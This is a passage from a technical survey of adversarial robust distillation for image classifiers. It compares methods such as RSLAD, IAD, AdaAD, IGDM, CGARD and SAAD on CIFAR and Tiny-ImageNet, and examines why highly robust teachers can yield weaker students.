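Zi and colleagues argued that a robust teacher's output is a better target than the true label throughout training. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), uses it for the clean image, for the attacked image and in the attack itself:

$$L_{\text{RSLAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{z}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(z)\big)$$

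The teacher still receives only the clean image, and the temperature is 1. The attack now searches for the image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's clean output, instead of the one on which the student's loss on the true label is highest. Results were best when the loss term for attacked images was weighted five times as heavily as the term for clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with a TRADES WRN-34-10 as the teacher, a ResNet-18 student trained with RSLAD reached 83.38% clean and 51.49% AA accuracy. ARD, retrained for the same 300 epochs, reached 84.40% and 49.70%. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's raised AA accuracy to 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss raised it to 49.94%. Making both changes raised AA accuracy by 1.8 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains, and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

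RSLAD also had little robust overfitting. Its AA accuracy fell by 0.2 points between the best checkpoint and the last, compared with 1.0 for ARD and 1.9 for TRADES over 300 epochs.

Soft labels help because of how a robust network spreads its probability over the classes, not merely because they are soft. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher's labels with ones that gave every wrong class the same small probability, the same student's AA accuracy fell to 47.88%. With soft labels from an ordinary, non-robust teacher, it fell to 42.87%, below their PGD-AT baseline of 45.83%. Clean accuracy was about two points higher in both cases.

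Goldblum and colleagues had already tried and rejected both of RSLAD's changes. In their tests, adding a clean distillation term sharply reduced robust accuracy, and using an attack that maximized the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without making the student more robust. The results may conflict because Goldblum and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, while Zi and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

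### IAD and the teacher's mistakes under attack

RSLAD's loss doesn't include the true label, so the student learns the wrong class wherever the teacher is wrong. The teacher can also fail on attacked images, because it was trained to resist attacks on itself, not on the student. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that a teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples falls steadily as the student trains and the attacks on it become harder.

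Zhu and colleagues proposed Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), which distinguishes three cases. If the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked image correctly, the student should rely on it fully. If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should also use its own clean output as a target. If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own output alone. They argued that the teacher cannot be wrong on the clean image and right on the attacked one, because an attack only makes a wrong prediction worse. That would hold if the attack targeted the teacher, but it targets the student.

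A gradual weight replaces the three cases. Let $T_y(x')$ be the probability that the teacher gives the true class on the attacked image, and let $a = T_y(x')^{b}$, with $b$ usually 0.1. The version built on ARD keeps the teacher's term at full weight and adds a second term, with weight $1-a$, that matches the student's output on the attacked image to its own output on the clean image. This term is essentially the matching term from TRADES. On CIFAR-10, it is left out for the first 60 of 200 epochs, when the student's own output is still poor.

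With $b = 0.1$, the student always learns from the teacher, even when it should ignore the teacher by Zhu and colleagues' argument. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.5, the weight on the student's own output is only 0.07. At a probability of 0.01, that weight is 0.37, still well below the teacher's weight of 1.

IAD was slightly more robust than ARD. When teacher and student were both ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.05% to 48.66% with a PGD-AT teacher and from 49.92% to 50.17% with a TRADES teacher. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either teacher.

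### AdaAD and DGAD bring the teacher into the search

ARD and RSLAD ask the student to give the same output on every image within the limit, namely the teacher's clean output. Even a robust teacher does not behave like that, since its confidence changes as the image changes. In Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD), from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, both networks see the same attacked image and the student matches the teacher's output on it. The attack searches for the image on which the two outputs differ most:

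$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(z)\,\|\,S(z)\big)$$

In the earlier example, suppose the teacher gives the true class 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. AdaAD uses 0.6 as the target, so it pushes the student's 0.4 up half as strongly as ARD does. This lower target may preserve clean accuracy. AdaAD's full loss also has a clean term like RSLAD's, but Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) point out in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* that the published implementation sets its weight to zero. When they gave the clean term more weight, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

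Huang and colleagues reported 54.23% AA accuracy for a ResNet-18 student. Lee and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same paper, 51.37% with a WRN-34-20 teacher, and got 52.47% in their rerun with that teacher. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, AdaAD beat RSLAD by 4.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of AA accuracy.

Zi and colleagues got a conflicting result when they tested a variant of RSLAD that replaced the teacher's clean output with its attacked output, both in the attack and in the attacked term of the loss. As described, this variant is AdaAD with a small clean term, but it reached only 79.04% clean and 49.83% AA accuracy. The results may differ because AdaAD's attack passes the gradient through the teacher as well as the student, while the variant may have treated the teacher's output as a constant. Passing the gradient through a large teacher at every attack step makes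 AdaAD slow. Without this gradient computation, an epoch in Lee and colleagues' tests took about a fifth of the time, but the student's AA accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 28.06% to 25.62%.

Using the teacher's attacked output also exposes the student to more of the teacher's errors. If the teacher in the example gave the true class only 0.3 under attack, AdaAD would push the student's 0.4 down. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, correct this by swapping the probabilities of the true class and the teacher's preferred class whenever the teacher is wrong. In the example, the target for the true class becomes 0.7.

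Park and Min's method, DGAD, also divides each batch by whether the teacher classifies the clean image correctly. If it does, the student trains on an attacked image, as in AdaAD. If not, the student trains only on the clean image, with the swapped label. MART, by contrast, gives extra weight to images that the network itself misclassifies. DGAD adds a term that keeps the student's clean and attacked outputs close for all images. Park and Min found that dividing the batch gave higher accuracy than AdaAD with one fixed weight for all images.

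### IGDM matches how the outputs change

Two networks can give the same output for an image and still respond differently to a small change in it. Lee and colleagues therefore also match the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which describes that response. Matching the gradients directly did not work well, so their Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM) matches them using only the networks' ordinary outputs.

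For an adversarially trained network, the output changes almost linearly within the attacker's limit. Lee and colleagues added random changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that a linear approximation missed the true output by only 1.2% to 1.6% of its size for three robust teachers. If $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ the change found by the attack, then

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx \big(f(x) + g^{T}\delta\big) - \big(f(x) - g^{T}\delta\big) = 2\,g^{T}\delta$$

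The output at the image itself cancels, leaving only the gradient's effect along $\delta$. IGDM computes this difference for both networks and penalises the student for any mismatch. Because $\delta$ changes at every step, the student gradually learns to match the teacher's gradient in many directions. The penalty can be added to any of the earlier methods.

On CIFAR-100, with a WRN-28-10 teacher at 38.83% AutoAttack accuracy, adding IGDM to ARD raised a ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy from 24.77% to 28.79%. Adding it to RSLAD raised the student's accuracy from 26.76% to 29.78%, and adding it to AdaAD raised it from 28.06% to 30.32%. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose. On CIFAR-10, with a different teacher, the gains were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.2 points for ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AdaAD.

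Adding IGDM to PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 raised AA accuracy from 18.86% to 29.16%, above AdaAD, although the student never had to match the teacher's output at any single image. The gain is partly due to a low baseline, since Zi and colleagues' PGD-AT network reached 21.79% at its best checkpoint. But 29.16% is still a strong result, and it suggests that how a robust teacher's output changes around an image is at least as useful a target as the output itself.

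IGDM also reduces the need for the teacher in the attack. When Lee and colleagues removed the teacher from AdaAD's search but kept the gradient penalty, the student still reached 29.34%.

The table shows these four methods in the notation of the ARD and RSLAD losses. It omits the clean terms that the usual settings switch off. $\hat T$ is the teacher's output after any swap.

| Method | What the attack on the student raises | What the teacher sees | What the training loss penalises |
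|---|---|---|---|
| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(z), y)$ | clean image for the target, attacked image for the weight $a$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x')) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\Vert S(x'))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(z)\Vert S(z))$ | attacked image | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\Vert S(x'))$ |
| DGAD | as AdaAD, only where the teacher is right on the clean image | attacked image where it is right, clean image where it is wrong | $\mathrm{KL}(\hat T(x')\Vert S(x'))$ or $\mathrm{KL}(\hat T(x)\Vert S(x))$, plus a gap between $S(x)$ and $S(x')$ |
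| IGDM | as in the method it joins | $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$, besides what that method needs | that method's loss, plus the mismatch between the two networks' differences |

### CGARD searches for two images

Squeeze training, the single-network method that pairs an adversarial example with a collaborative one, has a counterpart with a teacher. In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, introduced CGARD, which looks for an image $x'$ that is bad for the student and another, $x''$, that is good for the teacher:

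$$L_{\text{CGARD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'')\,\|\,S(x')\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

$$(x', x'') = \arg\max_{z,\,w}\, D\big(S(z), T(w)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{CE}(T(w), y) \le \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)$$

Here $D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, $w$ is a second image within the limit, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. As in squeeze training, the search starts from two noisy copies of the clean image. Each of its ten steps moves the first copy using the student's gradient and the second using the teacher's, both to widen the gap between the two outputs. If the teacher is less confident in the true class on the second copy than on the clean image, the search resets that copy to the clean image.

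Both terms of the loss act on the same student output, so they amount to a single soft label, $0.3\,T(x'') + 0.7\,T(x')$. Suppose, as before, that the teacher gives the true class 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The constraint makes $T_y(x'')$ at least 0.8, so the blended label gives the true class at least 0.66. CGARD in effect moves AdaAD's target towards the true class by an amount that depends on the image.

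Li, Liu and colleagues motivate this with a bound showing that an attacker needs a larger change to flip the teacher's decision when the teacher's loss is lower. The bound concerns only the teacher around $x''$ and does not show that a student learns more from the teacher's output there, so the support for CGARD comes from the experiments.

They retrained all the baselines and used a WRN-34-10 trained with squeeze training as the teacher. The comparison also includes PeerAiD, which trains a tutor network alongside the student. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AA accuracy.

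| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (WRN-34-10) | 84.75 / 54.33 | 84.75 / 54.33 | 59.40 / 29.19 | 59.40 / 29.19 |
| PGD-AT | 82.50 / 48.04 | 79.99 / 45.11 | 57.52 / 24.68 | 56.00 / 23.25 |
| TRADES | 82.78 / 47.63 | 80.98 / 46.51 | 56.32 / 22.69 | 56.82 / 23.18 |
| Squeeze training | 83.43 / 50.01 | 80.05 / 47.12 | 55.75 / 26.04 | 54.53 / 24.64 |
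| ARD | 83.29 / 50.01 | 81.80 / 48.67 | 58.44 / 26.42 | 57.25 / 26.02 |
| IAD | 82.84 / 50.10 | 81.44 / 48.06 | 57.82 / 26.80 | 57.41 / 26.36 |
| RSLAD | 82.98 / 51.49 | 83.11 / 50.28 | 56.55 / 28.00 | 56.78 / 26.94 |
| AdaAD | 84.28 / 52.02 | 83.86 / 49.95 | 58.91 / 27.80 | 57.95 / 25.55 |
| PeerAiD | 82.63 / 50.25 | 82.12 / 48.76 | 56.76 / 27.97 | 56.67 / 26.92 |
| CGARD | 82.96 / 52.46 | 82.19 / 50.86 | 56.93 / 28.49 | 56.79 / 27.66 |

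For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, squeeze training, which uses no teacher, matches ARD's robust accuracy of 50.01% and has slightly higher clean accuracy. IAD's robust accuracy is only 0.09 points higher. If ARD had been compared only with PGD-AT and TRADES, its teacher would have appeared to add at least two points. However, ARD beats squeeze training by 1.6 points of AA accuracy on the smaller MobileNet-V2, and by 2.7 points of clean accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Basic distillation seems to help most when the student is small or the task is hard.

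RSLAD and CGARD have higher AA accuracy than squeeze training in all four columns, RSLAD by 1.5 to 3.2 points and CGARD by 2.5 to 3.7. These gains are too large to dismiss, but the table doesn't include a single-network method with adversarial weight perturbation. In the original squeeze-training experiments, combining squeeze training with this perturbation brought a ResNet-18 close to RSLAD's result in the table.

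CGARD's lead over the best earlier method is much smaller, between 0.4 and 0.7 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CGARD's AA accuracy is 0.44 points higher than AdaAD's, but its clean accuracy is 1.32 points lower. Raising $\beta$ from 4 to 5 in TRADES gives nearly the same trade-off, with robust accuracy measured under PGD. On CIFAR-100, CGARD beats RSLAD without losing clean accuracy. The paper doesn't compare CGARD with IGDM or DGAD. Lee and colleagues combined AdaAD with IGDM and used a more robust teacher, and their ResNet-18 reached 84.83% clean and 54.02% AA accuracy on CIFAR-10. Results from different teachers can't be used to rank the methods, though, and Lee and Chung found that some of the most robust teachers produce students that do worse than networks trained with TRADES.

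Li, Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of CGARD separately. Searching for $x''$ first and then holding it fixed while searching for $x'$ gave 84.25% clean and 51.01% AA accuracy. Searching for both jointly raises AA accuracy by 1.45 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.29 points. With the joint search but only one of the two loss terms, AA accuracy was 51.84% or 51.83%, slightly below AdaAD, so CGARD's lead depends on blending the two targets.

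### When robustness must be proved

AutoAttack can show that a network is not robust on an image, but it cannot prove that the network is. A verifier can sometimes prove that no change within the limit alters the network's decision. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. Networks from ordinary adversarial training are very hard to verify. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image for each of their adversarially trained teachers, including one with 72.41% AA accuracy, and it could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

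Training for certified accuracy therefore needs a loss that makes proofs easier. The usual choice is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each input value with the range an attacker can reach, computes the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, and ends with a worst-case bound on the gap between the true class's logit and each other logit. The ranges contain every value the attacker can produce, but they can be wider than necessary. If two neurons always equal the same number between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but IBP treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training on the IBP loss alone keeps the ranges narrow but greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods combine it with a loss on attacked images.

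Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses ARD's matching term for the attacked images:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The teacher and student are seven-layer convolutional networks. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, mixes the IBP loss with the ordinary PGD-AT loss, so comparing it with the teacher-student method nearly isolates the teacher's contribution. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

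| Method | CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Here a teacher adds only 0.4 to 0.7 points of certified accuracy over MTL-IBP, and even that gain depends on tuning. In a second Tiny-ImageNet run, with one setting left at the value used for MTL-IBP, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 27.68%, just below MTL-IBP's, but its clean accuracy was 41.38%, more than five points higher than MTL-IBP's. On Tiny-ImageNet, then, the teacher's main benefit is again in clean accuracy. At the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture and no teacher, reached 40.39% certified accuracy,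 well above every method in the table.

Nearly all of the student's provable robustness comes from the IBP term. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student has 36.69% AA accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy, so the verifier can prove robustness for almost every image that the student still classifies correctly under attack. The teacher has a higher AA accuracy, 41.99%, and its clean accuracy is almost 20 points higher than the student's.

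RSLAD's advantage over ARD does not carry over to this setting. When Melis and colleagues replaced the matching term in AD-CERT with the full RSLAD loss, certified accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on all three tests, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

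## Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Most distillation papers use a moderately robust teacher, as Li, Liu and colleagues did for CGARD, although RobustBench offers networks with more than 70% AA accuracy. Lee and Chung used one of these networks as the teacher and got a less robust student. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD, which replaces the true label with the teacher's soft label throughout. A WRN-34-10 teacher with 56.94% AA accuracy produced a student with 52.21%, while the most robust teacher on the leaderboard, a WRN-94-16 with 73.71%, produced a student with 44.07%.

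The other methods had the same problem. With the 73.71% teacher, six existing distillation methods, including ARD, IAD, AdaAD and IGDM, reached between 41.66% and 44.94%, averaged over three runs. TRADES reached 46.46% without a teacher.

### The capacity gap

Zi and colleagues had found a milder version of this in 2021, when they distilled a ResNet-18 from six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to a WRN-34-10, which is about four times as large as the student, and then fell for a WRN-34-20 and a WRN-70-16. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, in which a very large teacher computes a function too complex for a small student to learn. However, they had trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES and taken the two largest from another group, so the training recipe changed along with the size.

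Lee and Chung tested 15 RobustBench teachers, each with six distillation methods. The table lists nine of these teachers in order of size, with the AA accuracy of their ResNet-18 students averaged over the six methods.

| Teacher network | Weights (millions) | Teacher AA (%) | Mean student AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54 | 45.37 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 13 | 58.50 | 46.72 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 63.38 | 42.05 |
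| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 59.53 | 48.50 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 56.94 | 51.87 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 71.59 | 46.51 |
| WRN-34-20 | 185 | 57.71 | 50.34 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 64.20 | 50.20 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 73.71 | 43.17 |

A teacher's size alone doesn't determine how robust its student will be. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as the student, yet its students are almost five points less robust than those of the WRN-70-16, which is 24 times as large. The two WRN-28-10 teachers share an architecture, but their students differ in robustness by more than six points.

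Size may still play a part. In three pairs of teachers, each pair drawn from a different paper, the larger network produced the weaker students. The pairs are the PreActResNet-18 and the WRN-28-10 with 63.38%, the WRN-34-10 and the WRN-34-20, and the WRN-82-8 and the WRN-94-16.

### Confident labels and adversarial variance

The teachers that produced weak students stayed very confident even on images altered to fool the student. The teachers that produced strong students spread their probability more widely across classes on such images but still classified them correctly.

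A soft label from an almost certain teacher is nearly identical to the true label, so distillation becomes close to PGD-AT. The WRN-28-10 teacher with 63.38% AA accuracy classified 99.4% of the training images correctly under the student's attack. With this teacher, ARD, IAD and RSLAD produced students with 40.57% to 40.79% AA accuracy, close to PGD-AT's 40.85%. The RSLAD student also showed the robust overfitting typical of PGD-AT. Its accuracy under PGD fell by 7.0 points between the best checkpoint and the last, compared with 5.4 points with the 73.71% teacher and 0.15 points with the 56.94% teacher.

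The 56.94% teacher may be less confident because of how it was trained. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argued that a label with all its probability on one class misrepresents ambiguous images and makes networks overconfident. They therefore trained this network on softened labels from a non-robust classifier, and added a TRADES-style term to bring its outputs on clean and attacked images closer together.

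To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung measured how much a student's behaviour under attack depends on the particular images it was trained on. Let $\hat y$ be a student's output on an attacked test image, which varies with the training set $D$. Let $\bar y$ be the average of these outputs over training sets, computed as a geometric mean for each class and rescaled to add up to 1. The expected loss under attack then splits into three parts:

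$$\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_k y_k \ln y_k\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k y_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar y_k}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

The first part is noise in the labels, which is zero if every image has one definite class. The second, adversarial bias, is the error of the average student. The third, adversarial variance, measures how much individual students differ from that average.

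Suppose there are two classes, and two students trained on different data assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 under attack. The geometric mean of their predictions, rescaled so that the two classes sum to 1, gives the true class a probability of 0.75. The students' average loss is 0.40, of which 0.29 is bias ($-\ln 0.75$) and 0.11 is variance.

Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into two random halves, distilling a student on each half from the same teacher, and repeating this with a second split. Using more splits changed the values but not the ranking of the four teachers. More confident teachers produced students with higher variance, and those students also overfitted more.

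That could still be a coincidence among a few teachers that differ in many ways, so a further test used only one teacher, the WRN-70-16 with 64.20% AA accuracy, whose students do well. As a growing share of the true label was mixed into this teacher's soft labels, adversarial variance rose steadily. Since the teacher itself never changed, this is good evidence that confident labels cause the variance.

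### Attacks that carry over to the teacher

Lee and Chung next asked why some teachers stay so confident on the student's attacked images. Their answer is that the attack often has little effect on the teacher. Let $x'$ be an image attacked to fool the student and $x^*$ the same image attacked to fool the teacher. They count the image as a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,T(x^*)\big)$$

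For an image to be transferable, the teacher's output under the student's attack must be at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its clean output. The teacher doesn't have to misclassify the image. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 when attacked directly. If the student's attack lowers this to 0.70, the divergence is 0.32 from the clean output and 0.02 from the directly attacked output, so the image is transferable. If the student's attack lowers it only to 0.93, the divergences are 0.004 and 0.29, so the image is not transferable.

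The table shows the four teachers that Lee and Chung examined most closely, all with RSLAD and a ResNet-18 student.

| Teacher | Teacher AA (%) | Student AA (%) | Fall in PGD accuracy, best to last (points) | Adversarial variance | Transferable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68 |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20 |
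| WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15 |

Student robustness rises and falls with the transferable share in this table, and roughly so across all 15 teachers. It is less clear that the share causes the robustness. Lee and Chung computed the share with a distilled student, so it depends on the result of the training as well as on the teacher.

Another experiment tested the idea by changing the training data. A student of the 73.71% teacher trained on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs and then continued on only part of the set. Continuing with the 4,839 images that were transferable at that point gave 44.00% AA accuracy, and continuing with the other 45,161 gave 43.05%. The much smaller set did slightly better, but discarding the non-transferable images is not a remedy. Training on everything gave 44.42%, and the small set also lowered clean accuracy from 84.28% to 80.70%.

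### SAAD weights images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung's method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but gives the transferable ones more weight. Testing the inequality for each image would require a separate attack on the teacher, so SAAD uses the entropy of the teacher's output as a substitute:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L_{\text{AD}}(x_i), \qquad w_i = -\sum_k T_k(x_i')\ln T_k(x_i')$$

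Here $L_{\text{AD}}$ is the AdaAD loss with IGDM's penalty on how the outputs change. If the teacher outputs 0.98 and 0.02 for two classes, the image's weight is the entropy $-0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02$, or about 0.10. An output of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of about 0.67, so that image counts almost seven times as much. The weights add almost no computation, because computing the loss already requires the teacher's output on the attacked image.

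The theoretical support for this substitute is weak. Lee and Chung proved that the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by at least $H + \ln m$, where $H$ is the entropy used as the weight and $m$ is the smallest probability in $T(x^*)$. They concede that the bound is useless for very confident teachers, whose $m$ is tiny. In fact, it can show that an image is transferable only when both outputs are uniform, because with $C$ classes $H$ is at most $\ln C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the sum is never above zero. The empirical support is better, since with the WRN-28-10 teacher, a randomly chosen transferable image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

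With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD trained a ResNet-18 student to 84.27% clean and 50.34% AA accuracy. Its AA accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of IGDM, the best of the six earlier methods. A variant, SAAD-C, also matches the student's clean output to the teacher's, mainly on images where the teacher is confident under attack. In the two-class example, it multiplies this matching term by 0.86 for the first image and 0.03 for the second. SAAD-C raised the student's clean accuracy to 85.54% and lowered its AA accuracy only to 50.14%.

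Part of SAAD's gain comes from weight averaging, which the earlier methods did not use in the main comparison. With the WRN-28-10 teacher, averaging alone raised IGDM from 44.76% to 48.18%, and SAAD reached 50.35%. Averaging would therefore account for about three-fifths of SAAD's lead over IGDM.

Even with SAAD, the strongest teacher isn't the best choice. With the less robust WRN-34-10 teacher, plain RSLAD's student reached 52.21% and IGDM's reached 53.45%. Lee and Chung also tested SAAD with a suitable teacher, the WRN-34-20 with 57.71%, and it nearly tied with IGDM, at 52.69% to IGDM's 52.55%. They argue that SAAD is still a safe default, because practitioners often can't choose their teacher or know in advance whether it is suitable. But squeeze training, which uses no teacher, roughly matched SAAD's 50.34% on the same kind of network, though with different training settings.

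The original failure was also less severe on harder image sets. On CIFAR-100, with a teacher at 42.66% AA accuracy, three of the six earlier methods did worse than TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, all six beat TRADES, by 4 to 9 points. SAAD had the highest AA accuracy on both sets, with 27.58% on CIFAR-100 against 24.81% for IGDM, and 23.42% on Tiny-ImageNet against 22.52%.

### Images that a small network never learns robustly

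Transferability describes which teachers fail but doesn't explain how a confident label harms the student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the harm to one group of training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, ten with each of six setups: PGD-AT, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took every network at its peak robust test accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. All 60 networks classified the same 21,899 attacked images correctly and got the same 5,217 wrong. Lee and Chung call the second group the robustly unlearnable set.

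The set depends on both the network and the attacker's limit. It contains 8,979 images for MobileNet-V2, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. For ResNet-18, it shrinks to 642 images at a limit of 4/255 and 38 at 2/255. This suggests that most of these images are too hard for a small network to learn under a strong attack, rather than simply mislabelled or unrecognisable.

"Unlearnable" refers to the peak of training. If PGD-AT continues, the network eventually fits these images, but apparently by memorising them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 images and left all other labels alone. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell as it had with the correct labels, so the correct labels had evidently taught it almost nothing that carried over to new images. Shuffling the labels of an equal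 number of learnable images seriously damaged robust test accuracy.

In a further experiment, replacing up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable images worsened robust overfitting for PGD-AT and for distillation from the confident WRN-28-10 teacher. With the less confident WRN-34-10 teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. The student trained with this teacher never reached 100% robust training accuracy, which suggests that it did not fit many of the unlearnable images.

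### A model with a good and a bad teacher

Lee and Chung then proved that this can happen in a simplified problem with two classes. An input consists of several patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. One patch contains the signal, which is $\alpha y\mathbf{u}$ in learnable inputs and $\alpha y\mathbf{v}$ in unlearnable ones. Here $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, $\alpha$ is the signal strength, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions. The other patches contain only random noise.

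The student is a two-layer network whose output simplifies to

$$f_S(X) = \sum_{r}\sum_{p} \langle \mathbf{w}_r, \mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

where $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the weight vector of the $r$-th filter and $\mathbf{x}_p$ the $p$-th patch. Lee and Chung keep every $\mathbf{w}_r$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so the student cannot detect the signal in unlearnable inputs. Both teachers are robust and give confident, correct answers on learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher's output is zero, which means a probability of one half for each class. The "bad" teacher can detect $\mathbf{v}$ and is confident there as well.

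The difference appears in the gradient. Write $\sigma$ for the function that turns an output into a probability, and $z$ for the student's attacked output multiplied by the label. The derivative of the distillation loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - \sigma\big(y f_T(X)\big)$$

On an unlearnable input, the student initially has nothing to base a prediction on, so $z$ is close to zero and $\sigma(z)$ is close to 0.5. The good teacher's probability is also 0.5, so the derivative is almost zero and the student's weights barely change. With the bad teacher, the derivative is about −0.5, so training keeps raising $z$. The student can raise $z$ only by responding to the noise patches of that input, so it memorises the noise.

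The first theorem covers adversarial training without a teacher. If all training inputs are learnable, the robust error on new learnable inputs tends to zero. If a few are unlearnable, the student memorises noise and its robust error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. The second theorem covers distillation when some training inputs are unlearnable. The robust error tends to zero with the good teacher, even if training continues past the point where a student of the bad teacher would have memorised the noise, but it is again at least about one half with the bad teacher. In every case the student learns $\mathbf{u}$. It fails with the bad teacher because an attacker can add a little of the memorised noise pattern to a new input and outweigh the signal.

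The theorems require strong assumptions. The signal must be much stronger than the noise, and the attacker's limit must lie between the two. The number of values per patch must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training inputs, and the number of unlearnable inputs must stay below roughly the logarithm of the number of values per patch. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting either condition, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, and 5,217 of them are unlearnable for ResNet-18. In the model, the training attack can change only the signal patch, whereas the test attack can change everything, so the student never trains against the kind of attack that later defeats it. Real PGD training has no such restriction and still produces robust overfitting.

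The theorems show that this mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it operates on photographs comes from the experiments. A simulation of the model with 200 inputs and 100 values per patch also breaks the size condition, yet it showed the predicted pattern. As the share of unlearnable inputs grew, robust test accuracy collapsed without a teacher and with the bad teacher, but stayed high with the good one.

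### One network as both a good and a bad teacher

Lee and Chung also compared teachers that had the same size, training method and data. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, usually from epoch 100 to 120, and the last checkpoint. They then used each as the teacher to train a new ResNet-18 with ARD. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in its student, and the last checkpoint made it worse.

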